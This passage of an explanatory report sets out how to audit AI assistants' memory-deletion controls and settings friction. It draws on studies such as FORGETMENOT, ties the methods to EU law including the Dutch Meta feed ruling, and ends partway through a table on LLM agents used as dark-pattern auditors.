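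The researchers then checked how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. Mozilla reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. For every 100 unwanted recommendations in the placebo group, whose button did nothing, people whose button sent "Not interested" still got about 89. Every group pressed the same button, so counting clicks would have given them all the same score.

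YouTube disputed the findings. The Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds* quotes a spokeswoman as saying that YouTube's controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because that could create echo chambers. The dispute is partly about which outcome to measure, since a button can work as the company intended without doing what the user wanted. Mozilla also accepts that one press may not be enough reason to suppress every later video on a topic.

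Repeated use can make a control much more effective. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) had simulated users watch 40 videos on a topic and then press "Not interested" up to 40 times. This removed 88% of the videos on that topic from their homepages, but had no significant effect on the videos YouTube suggested beside the one playing. Mozilla's data covered both kinds of recommendation, and its volunteers could keep watching similar videos, so Mozilla's 11% and this study's 88% may both be right.

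In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's "Not Interested" option on accounts with identical viewing histories, copied from one account to the others. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, but 4.75% for accounts that used the option. In 5 of 15 later runs, however, the topic became significantly more common again once the accounts resumed watching it. An auditor should therefore also check whether the effect lasts.

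### Planting facts in a test account

An auditor can test an assistant in a similar way, by comparing accounts that differ in one respect. Suppose the question is whether deleting a job from an assistant's memory works. The auditor opens two accounts with the same settings and holds the same ordinary conversations in both, except that in one the user mentions repairing church organs for a living. The test then has five steps:

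1. Confirm in a new chat that the assistant uses the fact. If it never did, its silence after deletion would prove nothing.
2. Use the control as the company's instructions describe.
3. Wait for the period set in the endpoint.
4. Ask both accounts the same questions in new chats. Some should be direct, such as "What do I do for work?", and some indirect, such as "Which evening class would build on my experience?"
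5. Compare the answers.

The account that never received the fact shows how often the assistant gets it right by guessing. The auditor can then calculate how much of the original effect remains:

share remaining = (after − never told) ÷ (before − never told)

Each term is the percentage of answers that reveal the fact. If it was 80% before deletion, 20% afterwards and 15% in the account that was never told the fact, the share remaining is (20 − 15) ÷ (80 − 15), or about 8%. Without the second account, the auditor might have reported that the assistant still used the deleted fact in 20% of its answers.

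The auditor needs a different comparison for a preference, because there may be no fact for an answer to reveal. If they plant a preference for short answers, they can ask both accounts about a medicine after the deletion and compare how many of the important warnings each answer includes.

### What five assistants kept

*FORGETMENOT* used planted facts to test ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal details in 11 categories, such as diet, job, health and finances. They chose unusual details, such as a rare chronic illness in a young adult, to make lucky guesses less likely. A program typed conversations into free accounts, in which the invented people mentioned these details while asking for help with other things but never asked the assistant to remember anything.

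The researchers tested three memory settings: keeping everything, deleting chat history but keeping saved memory, and deleting both. In each setting, they used the program to ask about every detail directly ("Do you remember my…?") and indirectly, for example by requesting a task that needed it. They repeated the questions three times. The study took about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026, including some with a second set of accounts that received the details in another way.

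With the chats deleted but saved memory kept, the researchers compared what users could see with what the assistants still revealed. Converted from percentages into numbers of details, the results for the first set of accounts were:

| Assistant | Shown on the memory page | Given when asked "What do you remember about me?" | Given when asked about each detail | Found in any of these ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
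| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Replika | 32 | 35 | 40 | 49 |

In *FORGETMENOT*, the memory pages showed users roughly half of the details that direct questions brought out. Of 83 details, the pages showed about 17 per assistant and direct questions brought out about 35. The pages showed about 42% of everything the researchers found in any of the three ways. The abstract puts the gap between visible and stored memory at "around 20%", but this does not mean that users could see 80% of what the assistants stored. The figure is the average difference between the shares of the 83 details found by the two methods, which was 21.2 percentage points.

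The average also combines very different results. Claude's memory page showed as many details as direct questions brought out, while Copilot's and Gemini's showed none. Both companies have changed their pages since the test, so those zeros apply to older versions. The answers can't show where a detail came from. It might have come from a hidden profile or a chat that the company had not finished deleting.

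The researchers then deleted the saved memories as well and waited 48 hours. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the detail in question:

| Assistant | Direct questions, saved memory kept | Direct questions, everything deleted | Indirect prompts, everything deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 | 6.4 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 | 13.7 |
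| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 | 2.9 |
| Replika | about 26 | 13.4 | 12.1 |

Deleting saved memories removed nearly all the leakage from Claude, about a quarter of it from ChatGPT and almost none from Copilot. After the deletion, ChatGPT still revealed that one invented user had ulcerative colitis, was estranged from their parents and had received approval for a work visa, details it is unlikely to have guessed together.

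The rates for individual products are less certain. In the second set of accounts, the rate for direct questions after deletion was only 1.9% for Copilot, but 5.0% for Claude and 7.9% for Gemini. A language model judged the answers and disagreed with human reviewers about one time in 100, so judging errors alone could explain Claude's 0.6%. The study is good evidence that deletion can leave personal details behind, but its rates are too uncertain to rank the companies.

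According to the appendix, Google's documentation told users to delete all their memories through "manage memory", but the researchers found that the option was unavailable. An auditor who relied on help pages would have missed this problem. The researchers followed alternative instructions, using the same procedure they had used to delete Gemini's chat history.

This also makes Gemini's fall from 10.3% to zero hard to interpret, because the researchers had no separate memory control to use. The earlier deletion may have needed more time to take effect.

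### Silence, removal and never having known

An assistant can stop mentioning a fact that it still holds. Ramesh (2026), in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, separates three outcomes that users might all call forgetting:

- **Silence:** the assistant stops mentioning the fact.
- **Removal:** the system no longer uses the stored record of it.
- **A match:** the system behaves like one that never had the record.

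Ramesh heads the company behind the method he tested. He used Gemma 3, a Google model that researchers can run and modify. As Gemma reads a conversation, it computes numerical vectors from the text and uses them when it answers. Ramesh recorded which exchange each vector came from, so that when a user asked the system to forget an exchange, it could exclude the vectors from that exchange. The method does not erase copies in logs or databases.

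He compared this edited memory with two alternatives. In one, the model kept the record but was told to forget it. In the other, it reread the conversation with the exchange left out. One conversation mentioned a mortgage pre-approval of $350,000 and later an update to $400,000. When told to forget the update, the model still answered $400,000. With the edited memory, it answered $350,000, as it did after rereading the conversation without the update.

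Ramesh repeated the comparison on 96 conversation histories, built from 32 groups of related material. The model revealed the deleted answer in 54 histories when told to forget, in 15 with the edited memory and in 13 when it had never had the exchange. The 54 failures show that an instruction to forget isn't the same as deletion. A stronger model might follow the instruction more reliably, but then its not revealing the answer would be even weaker evidence that the answer had been removed.

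On this test, but not on others, the edited memory came close to matching one that had never held the record. Ramesh checked whether an observer could tell the two apart using the probabilities of possible answers. The scores for 16 records ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a separate pilot, editing made the deleted answer less likely than it was for a model that had never had it. One likely reason is that the exchange had already influenced the vectors for later parts of the conversation.

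Most people who want an assistant to stop mentioning an old job don't need its answers to exactly match those from an account that never received the fact. An exact match could matter to somebody who wants to hide that they ever discussed a pregnancy, although an observer would need the answer probabilities to use Ramesh's test. An auditor outside the company can't inspect the stored record. The closest available test is to compare answers from the two accounts, but even identical answers would not prove that the company had erased anything.

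### How a test can mislead

An assistant can guess a detail correctly without remembering it. *FORGETMENOT* does not report results for an account that was never given the details, and some of the details, such as gender, have few likely values. After deletion, Copilot still gave details such as a job promotion, which is easy to guess for someone with a job. Replika revealed mental health details in about 69% of the relevant answers, but a companion app might describe anyone who confides in it as anxious. These results need a baseline, unlike the ulcerative colitis, which is hard to guess. One option is to follow *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which includes a model with no memory between conversations in its comparison as the best case for deletion.

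*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting any correct reconstruction after deletion as a disclosure, no matter how often an assistant that never saw the secret would also get it right. That makes sense for someone worried about what others could learn from their account. But an auditor who wants to know whether the delete button works should subtract the rate of correct guesses made without exposure to the secret, because otherwise a working button will appear to fail.

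Testing too early can also cause a false alarm. OpenAI allows itself a 30-day delay when a user turns off ChatGPT's use of past chats. If deleting chats involves a similar delay, some of the leakage that *FORGETMENOT* measured after 48 hours might have disappeared later. The auditor should still report the early result, because users are exposed to any leakage in the meantime.

The auditor's own questions can put the fact back into the assistant's memory. Asking "Do you still know that I repair organs?" gives the assistant the fact, which it may save again. Even a neutral question can affect later answers if the reply reveals the fact and becomes part of the chat history. The auditor should leave the fact out of every question and, where possible, use separate copies of the test account for different groups of questions.

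An assistant may have other sources for the same fact. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how memory systems write new memories from old ones. In one run, 2,795 conversational turns produced 967 of these derived memories, so deleting the original message could leave its content in a later summary. The paper also reports that version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely available memory program, copied the text of deleted memories into a history table.

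A fact can sometimes be recovered even when no copy of it remains. *MemCut* (2026) tested experimental memory systems by deleting the messages in which users had disclosed 456 facts. In one system, the share of questions the assistant answered correctly fell from 91–95% to 57–60%. But across the systems, the researchers could still recover 85–99% of the facts, mostly from indirect evidence. For example, someone who deletes the statement "I repair church organs" may leave behind a dozen messages about pipes, bellows and getting the keys from the vicar.

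Whether this counts as a failure depends on the endpoint. A button that promises to delete one entry can work even if the assistant infers the same fact from old chats. To distinguish a broken button from this kind of inference, the auditor can state one fact in a single message and scatter clues to another across many chats. If, after deletion, the assistant stops using the first fact but still uses the second, the button probably works and the assistant is probably inferring the second fact from old chats.

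A test with too few questions can produce a false pass. When *FORGETMENOT* asked Copilot directly for an invented user's birth date, Copilot answered that it had no such memory, but it gave the date in reply to an indirect prompt. A refusal is not evidence of deletion either. Gemini cited privacy or safety policy in 27.5% of its answers to indirect prompts.

Repeating the same question matters too. For one question in Ramesh's study, the model produced the exact stored phrase in only 9 of 200 attempts, even though the record was still in memory. An auditor who asked once and searched for that phrase would have missed the record about 95% of the time.

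Asking more questions lets an auditor detect rarer leaks. If an assistant reveals a deleted fact in 5% of its answers, and the answers are independent, an auditor who asks ten questions has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of missing the leak. With 60 questions, the chance falls to about 5%. An auditor who reports "no leakage" should say how many questions they asked.

### What the user can see

Users won't ask an assistant 60 questions after every deletion, so they need a simpler way to tell whether it worked. The usual checks are unreliable. A message saying "Memory deleted" gives no information about chats or files that contain the same fact. Checking that the entry is gone from the memory page is better, but how much better depends on the product. In *FORGETMENOT*, the page showed 21 of the 26 details found in Claude but only 33 of the 67 found in ChatGPT.

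Asking "What do you remember about me?" can be a worse check than looking at the page. Claude gave five details in reply to that question, but 21 when the researchers asked about each detail. ChatGPT gave 26 and 59. A better check is to open a new chat and make a request that the deleted fact would affect. The parent who is tired of golf could ask for weekend plans several times. If golf keeps appearing, the deletion has probably failed, though its absence may only be luck.

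Companies could give users better evidence of a deletion by showing a dated record of what the assistant removed, which chats and files still mention the same thing, and when any remaining copies will expire. *FORGETMENOT* recommends that regulators require companies to disclose everything about a user that can influence an assistant's later behaviour, and to ensure that the assistant no longer retrieves or uses deleted information. If companies did both, an entry's absence from the memory page would be good evidence that the assistant no longer used that information.

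An auditor can also test whether people draw the right conclusion from the confirmation. After participants finish a deletion task, the auditor asks whether they expect the assistant to use the fact again, and compares their answers with the results from the planted facts. Wrongly believing that the fact is gone is the more serious mistake, because people may then let somebody else use the account.

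## Deciding when friction puts a control out of reach

An auditor may find that a reset takes five clicks, that 23% of people complete it without help, and that 8% of a deleted fact's effect remains. To decide from these measurements whether the control is out of reach, the auditor also needs a standard, and two reasonable standards can lead to opposite conclusions about the same control.

### Four possible standards

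Suppose that two assistants leave memory off until users switch it on, which takes three clicks, and let them reset it later. On one assistant, the reset takes six clicks and is on a page called "Memory". On the other, it takes three clicks, through a page called "Context sources" and a button labelled "Refresh". An auditor gives 40 people a complaint about each assistant without naming any setting. With these invented figures, four standards give the following verdicts:

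| Standard | Reset under "Memory" | Reset under "Context sources" |
|---|---|---|
| No more than four clicks | Fails (6) | Passes (3) |
| No more clicks to reset than to switch on | Fails (6 against 3) | Passes (3 against 3) |
| At least half of users succeed unaided | Passes (32 of 40) | Fails (9 of 40) |
| The friction does more good than harm | Depends on what the extra steps prevent | Fails, because clearer labels would cost almost nothing |

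A limit on steps is the easiest standard to apply, and designers know in advance what it requires. But someone has to choose the limit, and the number of steps may be a poor predictor of whether users can reach a control. In Habib and colleagues' website tests, two routes of almost equal length differed greatly in difficulty.

A symmetry test, such as the equal clicks principle, needs no numerical threshold because it compares the friction of one choice with that of its opposite. It shows whether a company favours one choice over the other, but not whether people can reach either, since both could be equally hard to find. There is also nothing to compare the reset with when memory is on by default.

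A control is buried if most people who want its effect fail to reach it, so the threshold that best fits the definition is a minimum success rate of 50%. Nine successes in 40 attempts are compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 38%, so the auditor can call that control buried. With 22 successes, the range would be about 38% to 71%, and the auditor would have to test more people before giving a verdict. A sensible rule, set before testing, is to fail a control only if the whole range is below 50% and pass it only if the whole range is above 50%.

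The overall share of participants who succeed can meet the standard even when nobody in a particular group does. If four of the 40 participants use a screen reader and none of them reaches the reset, the "Memory" page still passes with 32 successes. The auditor should therefore apply the standard to each important group separately, which makes it the most expensive of the four standards.

### Weighing what a step costs against what it protects

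Atzori proposes a cost-benefit test for single steps. An organisation should simplify, digitise or remove a step if

Δ(TC + OC) − ΔE > 0

The first term is the saving in transaction costs (TC) and opportunity costs (OC), and ΔE is the loss of what he calls efficiency. His measures of efficiency are closer to what most people would call effectiveness. They include error rates, whether the process still achieves its purpose, whether people still comply with the rules, and side effects. For a step in a memory reset, the terms could mean:

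| Term | Meaning for a memory reset |
|---|---|
| Transaction costs saved | Less searching, less puzzling over options, fewer actions, less worry and fewer pointless rules |
| Opportunity costs saved | Time the user gets back, which is worth more if the reset is urgent, for example just before lending somebody the phone |
| Efficiency lost | More accidental or unauthorised resets, and any fall in the share of users who end up with the memory they wanted |

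Suppose that 10,000 people reset their assistant's memory each month and that their time is worth $30 an hour. A ten-second password prompt takes about 28 hours of their time in total, worth $833. If the prompt prevents 50 unwanted resets a month, and each would have taken the user two hours of re-explaining things to the assistant, it saves time worth $3,000 and should stay. A compulsory 45-second survey takes time worth $3,750 a month and should be removed if it protects nobody.

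An obscure label also fails this test. Renaming "Context sources" to "Memory" reduces search time and raises the share of people who reach the reset. Because efficiency increases, ΔE is negative, and subtracting it strengthens the case for renaming.

Atzori's arithmetic has two weaknesses. He counts the time a step takes as a transaction cost and uses it again to calculate opportunity costs, so an auditor must take care to count each minute only once. His formula also allows a step to be removed at some loss of efficiency if the savings are larger, but he also writes that removing a step must increase efficiency. Under that stricter wording, a check that delayed everyone by ten minutes would stay if it prevented a single accident.

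He also admits that estimating the loss means working out what would have happened without the step, which can be speculative. He recommends removing steps experimentally and recording what goes wrong. A company can run such experiments on its own settings, but an outside auditor can't.

The harder problem is deciding whose purpose the process serves. Atzori wrote for public administrations, but a company that values the memories it stores about users could count every abandoned reset as a success. The auditor has to define efficiency by the outcome the user wanted, or the test will favour whatever the company already does.

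### Friction that protects users

Any reasonable test should allow some friction. A reset of Claude's memory is permanent, and one confirmation screen takes little effort and helps prevent accidental resets. Atzori gives identity verification as an example of friction proportionate to a risk, in his case fraud. With an assistant, the risk is that somebody who picks up an unlocked phone reads or wipes what is stored there.

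Companies can also protect people from accidental loss without adding a step by keeping deleted memories recoverable for a while, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does for 30 days. They should also offer immediate deletion, with a confirmation step, for users who want the information gone right away.

None of this justifies making the control hard to find. A confirmation screen mainly stops people who pressed the button by mistake, while an obscure menu stops people who know what they want but not where to look. Hiding the page doesn't prevent accidental deletion either, because opening a settings page deletes nothing.

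A company can more easily justify placing a control deep in a menu than giving it an obscure name. A menu has limited room, so moving the memory setting to the top pushes something else down, perhaps a setting that more people need. An auditor should accept that argument for an extra level or two if the company can show how often people want each setting. The argument does not excuse an obscure name, because a clear one usually takes up no more room.

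### What "as simple as" could mean

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adopted a rule in 2024 that required cancelling a subscription to be as simple as signing up. Awakan, Aroonwechkul and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning Trust*, point out that neither the rule nor the research around it specified what "as simple as" meant in practice. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. The court did not rule on the objections to the rule's substance, and the FTC began a new rulemaking in March 2026.

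*Redesigning Trust* proposes a definition based on three counts. Steps (S) are moves from one screen to the next, inputs (I) are fields that users must fill in, and prompts (P) are interruptions such as confirmations and retention offers. The cost of a route is then:

C = w₁S + w₂I + w₃P

The weights (w) represent how much effort each kind of action takes. Nobody has established the right weights, and the choice can change which task counts as harder. In the paper's illustrative example, signing up for a credit card takes three steps, four inputs and one prompt, while cancelling takes six steps, no inputs and three prompts. With weights of 1 for steps, 1.5 for inputs and 2 for prompts, signing up scores 11 and cancelling scores 12, so cancelling is harder. If the weight for inputs rises to 2, signing up scores 13 and cancelling looks easier.

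Awakan and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each count separately. They prove that leaving involves no more total friction than joining under every possible set of weights if and only if it takes no more steps, inputs or prompts. If any count is higher for leaving, a critic can give that count all the weight and show that leaving involves more friction. In the example, cancelling takes more steps and more prompts than joining, so it fails the comparison regardless of how prompts are weighted.

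The proposed rules are designed to stop a provider from evading them in obvious ways. Fixed ceilings on steps and prompts stop a provider from lengthening sign-up to justify a longer cancellation process. Counting starts at the home screen after login, so the steps needed to find the cancellation process are included. A dialogue counts as one prompt only if it offers a single choice between going ahead and stopping, stays within a word limit and asks for no data. Buttons for cancelling must be as prominent as those for signing up, and the wording must be factual.

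These rules improve on a bare click count. But Awakan and colleagues demonstrated them only on their own credit card prototype, where cancelling took three steps and one prompt. One of the authors checked the prototype by inspection. They report no evidence about how users behave, and they acknowledge that an interface could meet the limits and still manipulate people through wording or timing.

*Redesigning Trust* assumes that the user has already decided to leave and that the provider carries out the request. An audit of an assistant's memory settings can't assume either, because many users don't know about the feature and some deletions leave information behind. When memory is on by default, no off switch could satisfy the comparison. The audit would then have to rely on the fixed ceilings alone, and the paper offers no general method for setting them.

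### Meeting the limit without helping anyone

A company that faced a four-click limit could turn the six-click "Memory" page into the three-click "Context sources" page by merging two menus, dropping a confirmation and renaming what was left. It would then comply with the limit, but the number of people who succeed would fall from 32 to nine out of 40. The company need not be acting cynically, since a team with a target for clicks and none for labels will naturally work on clicks.

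A company could also reduce the click count by putting 60 switches on one long page, where users scroll instead of clicking, or by putting an unlabelled icon on the home screen. It could count a typed request to "forget everything" as a one-click route. In the wayfinding tests, unfamiliar labels held up teenagers on short routes.

The share of people who succeed is harder to fake, because the most direct way to raise it is to make the control easier to find. Whoever runs the test can still manipulate it. A company could recruit experienced users, name the setting in the task, or advertise the memory page in the app during the week of the audit. An independent auditor can prevent most of this by writing the complaint, recruiting the participants and keeping the test dates secret. Click counts can then help auditors choose which controls to test and explain why one failed.

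### Standards in European law

Article 7(3) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. If a company relies on a user's single click to accept a notice as consent for its assistant to store sensitive topics, requiring five clicks to withdraw that consent would be hard to defend.

But Article 7(3) applies only when a company relies on consent. Consent under the GDPR requires a clear affirmative act, so a company that turns memory on by default must rely on another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests. Users still have rights to object and to have data erased, and the company must make those rights easy to exercise. However, the legal standard then has the same gap as the clicks ratio, because there is no act of consent to compare the route with.

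Articles 25 and 27(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead set standards for interfaces without a numerical threshold. Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to choose freely. Article 27(3) covers recommender systems, which decide the order in which people see content. If a platform offers several options for that order, the control for choosing between them must be "directly and easily accessible" from the place where the content appears.

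A Dutch court had to decide what those words required. Facebook and Instagram offered a feed that did not depend on profiling, but Instagram put the option behind its logo and Facebook put it in a separate menu, according to Neowin's *Meta must stop forcing algorithmic feeds on users, court rules*. Bits of Freedom (2025), the digital rights organisation that sued Meta, which owns both apps, said that the apps returned to the profiled feed whenever users reopened them.

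On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in preliminary proceedings that Meta had broken the DSA. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the judge found that making people choose "again and again" caused choice fatigue and infringed their autonomy, contrary to Article 25. The judge also held that moving to another section of the app did not count as a decision to return to profiling. The court ordered Meta to preserve the choice and to make the option directly and easily accessible on the pages where it had not been.

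To show what "easily accessible" meant, the court pointed to the comments section of the same apps, where users could press "For you" or "Latest" directly. Such a comparison is a practical way to set a threshold without choosing a number, because a company that makes one choice easy to find has shown that it can do so. An auditor of an assistant could likewise compare the memory page with the settings the company displays prominently.

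Meta appealed, but withdrew its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest the finding in full proceedings. On 10 March 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, at €100,000 a day. Meta had made the changes in January for all but about 4% of users, who had to wait until mid-March. The court accepted that this percentage was small but noted that it was still a significant number of people.

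In the appeal, Bits of Freedom argued that Instagram users would not understand that a small "v" beside "For You" led to the other feed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding it sufficiently plausible that people recognise the symbol as a dropdown menu. The judgment mentions no test with users. The court may well have been right, but an audit that gave 40 people a suitable task could have provided evidence either way.

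Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, found that courts and enforcers make only limited use of scholarly work. Of the 79 studies of dark patterns they started from, more relied on experts examining interfaces (36) than on experiments (14).

By August 2026, Meta appeared to be complying with all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026). Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri notes that the European Commission has not officially interpreted Article 27(3).

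### Which rules reach an AI assistant

The GDPR applies to assistants that process the personal data of people in the EU. It is much less certain that the DSA applies. Its Articles 25 and 27 bind online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public, and an assistant that holds private conversations does not obviously qualify. An assistant built into a social network more plausibly qualifies, but Article 27(3) is about the order in which a platform presents information, whereas memory changes the content of an answer. Article 25 also excludes practices that the GDPR already covers, which may include obstacles to deleting personal data.

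An auditor could still use the Dutch court's reasoning where the DSA does not apply. Gemini users can turn off Personal Intelligence for a single chat, but they must repeat that choice in every new chat, much as Meta's apps made users repeat theirs. The comparison is not exact, because Google also offers a lasting way to disconnect the connected apps, but a product with only the temporary option would have the defect the court condemned.

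The EU's AI Act applies directly to AI systems. As Gunawan and colleagues describe it, Article 5 prohibits "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that impair users' decisions. The prohibition applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so it would rarely cover an awkward settings menu. In the United States, privacy laws in California and Colorado prohibit dark patterns.

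The European Commission published its proposal for a broader law, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would turn the existing directive on unfair commercial practices into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific obligations. The Act would make dark patterns illegal, and The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports possible fines of up to 6% of global turnover.

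The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act covers commercial practices towards consumers, so it should apply to companies that sell AI assistants. It is less clear how well it would protect people who use them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave its effect on AI agents for later analysis. Auditors cannot yet use the proposal as a standard because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have not taken positions on it.

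### Principles or bright lines

Lawmakers can state a principle, such as "settings should be easy to change", or set a fixed rule, such as a maximum number of steps. Mills (2024), in *Deceptive choice architecture and behavioral audits*, argues for principles because a design that is easy for one user can be tricky for another with weaker digital skills. Regulators also can't foresee every design, and rigid rules could deter companies from designs that help people.

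Mills would allow exceptions even to the principle that an account should be as easy to close as to open. Customers benefit when a gambling account is easier to close than to open, while a basic savings account may serve people better if it is easier to open than to close. He would require companies to produce evidence that they had considered ease of use, and would treat a failure to do so as a breach. Regulators or independent firms would check compliance through behavioural audits, which extend sludge audits to designs that make a harmful choice too easy. He warns that consultancies would have a reason to find problems if they also sold the solutions.

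Mills concedes that principles can be ambiguous and that companies can follow their wording while defeating their purpose. Clear rules, or bright lines, reduce uncertainty and may protect vulnerable people better. Mills also reports the view of the legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz that researchers broadly agree on the common types of dark pattern, which suggests that lawmakers could ban some of them. A draft of the Digital Fairness Act took this approach, according to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). Awakan and colleagues add that with a fixed limit on steps and prompts, designers don't have to argue about whether each addition is manipulative.

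The Dutch case suggests that the better choice depends on the defect. Anyone can check in a minute whether a setting stays in place after the app is closed, and the result does not vary with the user's skill. A bright-line rule works well there, as it would for a compulsory survey before deletion or a "delete" button that deletes nothing. Counting screens cannot establish whether people can find a setting, because that depends on who they are and what they call the problem.

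A regulator could let companies arrange their menus as they liked, provided that a stated share of ordinary users, starting from a complaint, reached the endpoint unaided. The 50% line is enough to identify a buried control, but it is a low standard for a pass, since almost half of the people who want a change could still fail. A regulator might reasonably require 80%, and more where the stored information is sensitive. Experiments cannot determine that figure, because it depends on how many failures a society is willing to accept.

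## Repeating the audit across versions, accounts and products

A verdict on a control applies only to the version the auditor tested. The memory controls of Claude, Copilot and Gemini all changed between August and November 2026, so an audit from June would describe menus that many users no longer see.

Menus also differ on the same day between plans, regions and devices, so nobody could check a result labelled only "Gemini, November 2026".

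### How quickly interfaces change

No published study appears to have tracked assistant settings month by month. The closest evidence is on cookie banners. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2026) followed 2,400 websites for nine months. Every month, software visited each site with a fresh browser profile and an internet address from the right region, then saved the privacy policy, the page's code and screenshots. A classifier sorted the banners into five designs, including one that hides the "reject" button and one with boxes already ticked.

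Of the banners that hid the "reject" button in one month, about 61% had the same design a month later. Even the most stable design persisted only 72% of the time. The true rate of change is probably lower, because the classifier missed about a quarter of the hidden "reject" buttons in a hand-labelled test, and a mistake in either month looks like a redesign. An auditor who automates this work should check a sample of the apparent changes by hand.

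### Comparing promises with screens

Guo also scored how well each site's banner matched its privacy policy:

A = Σ w × 1[c ⇒ u]

Here c is a promise in the policy, such as easy rejection, and u is the on-screen feature that would fulfil it. The term 1[c ⇒ u] equals 1 if the site keeps the promise and 0 if it doesn't. The weights w are 0.4 for a visible "Reject all" button, 0.3 for optional tracking being off by default, 0.2 for rejecting in two steps or fewer, and 0.1 for a way to reopen the choice later. A site that promised all four but provided only the button and rejection within two steps would score 0.6.

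The median score was 0.09 higher in the EU group than in the American group. After regulators announced enforcement action, the share of banners with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points. Only repeated measurements can detect such a response. Guo also found higher scores on sites with that button, partly because the button carries the largest weight in the score.

Another weakness of the formula is that it would give a perfect score of 1 to a policy that contains no promises, because in standard logic "if c, then u" is true whenever c is false. An auditor should report how many promises a company made as well as how many it kept.

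The same comparison would also work for assistants. The auditor saves the company's help page on the day of the test, treats each instruction as a claim, and looks for the matching control. This would catch mismatches like the one *FORGETMENOT* reports, where Google's documentation described a delete option that the researchers could not find. But OpenAI's help page says that ChatGPT's memory controls "may include" six items, which no screenshot could contradict. The auditor should count such statements separately as untestable.

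### Which accounts and dates to test

Testing every combination is impractical. Four assistants, three plans, three regions and three devices make 108 combinations, or 1,296 audits a year if each is audited monthly. A smaller design starts with one ordinary account for each assistant and changes only the plan, region or device each time. That takes seven set-ups per assistant, or 28 in all.

This plan can miss a difference that appears only when two features combine, such as a page missing from the phone app for free accounts but not for paying ones. Adding a few randomly chosen combinations each month would catch some of these differences.

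Companies also release features to a fraction of users first, so accounts with the same set-up can show different menus. If a company shows a new menu to a random 20% of accounts, there is a 64% chance (0.8²) that two test accounts both lack it. The auditor would need 14 accounts to bring the chance that they all lack it below 5%. Asking volunteers to send screenshots of their own settings menus would be cheaper than maintaining 14 accounts for every set-up.

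The auditor should keep some accounts all year and open new ones each month. The old accounts show when a menu changes for existing users, who may keep an earlier layout, and the new ones show what a newcomer sees.

Not every part of the audit needs repeating each month. A step count is cheap, while a test with 40 participants isn't. What has changed can determine what to repeat:

| Change since the last audit | What to repeat |
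|---|---|
| More or fewer screens, with the same labels and starting point | The step count |
| A new label, icon or starting point | The step count and the test with users |
| A new way of storing or retrieving memories | The test with planted facts |
| No visible change | The step count monthly, and the planted facts every few months |

The last row matters because a company can change how its assistant stores memories without touching a single menu.

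### What to record

To reproduce a route, another auditor needs the task's account details and starting state, and the screenshots and version numbers that Dong and colleagues kept. An audit that others will repeat later should also record:

- the age of the account and any employer's restrictions
- the date and time, the device and the browser version
- each attempt in full, including wrong turns
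- the company's help page as it stood that day

Records like these would have helped explain why Mills and colleagues' two auditors disagreed. Guo also gives each saved file a time stamp and a digital fingerprint computed from its contents, which would reveal later changes.

The auditor should also publish any software used, because its quirks can affect the result. *FORGETMENOT* had to automate the assistants' websites because the companies' APIs lacked long-term memory. The researchers logged in and completed the security checks by hand, and the software then reused the session. Gemini displays its answers gradually, so the software read each one up to five times, until two readings in a row matched. Otherwise, an answer cut off halfway could look like a forgotten fact.

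### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent that can operate a browser could do much of this repetitive work. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested one on the websites of 456 data brokers, which trade in personal information. California gives people the right to see the data these companies hold about them. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, had to find out how to request that data and work through the form without submitting it. It then had to report which of eight dark patterns it had met and cite its evidence.

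The researchers built a benchmark of 100 sites to score the agent. One person in California followed the same procedure on each site, and two annotators judged which patterns were present. On the first 20 sites, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.74 on the next 20. One of them then labelled the other 60 alone, so the benchmark depends on judgement.

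The agent's accuracy depended heavily on its instructions:

| Instructions given to the agent | Labels correct | Share of real patterns found | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions of the patterns | 70.8% | 60.1% | 61.0% |
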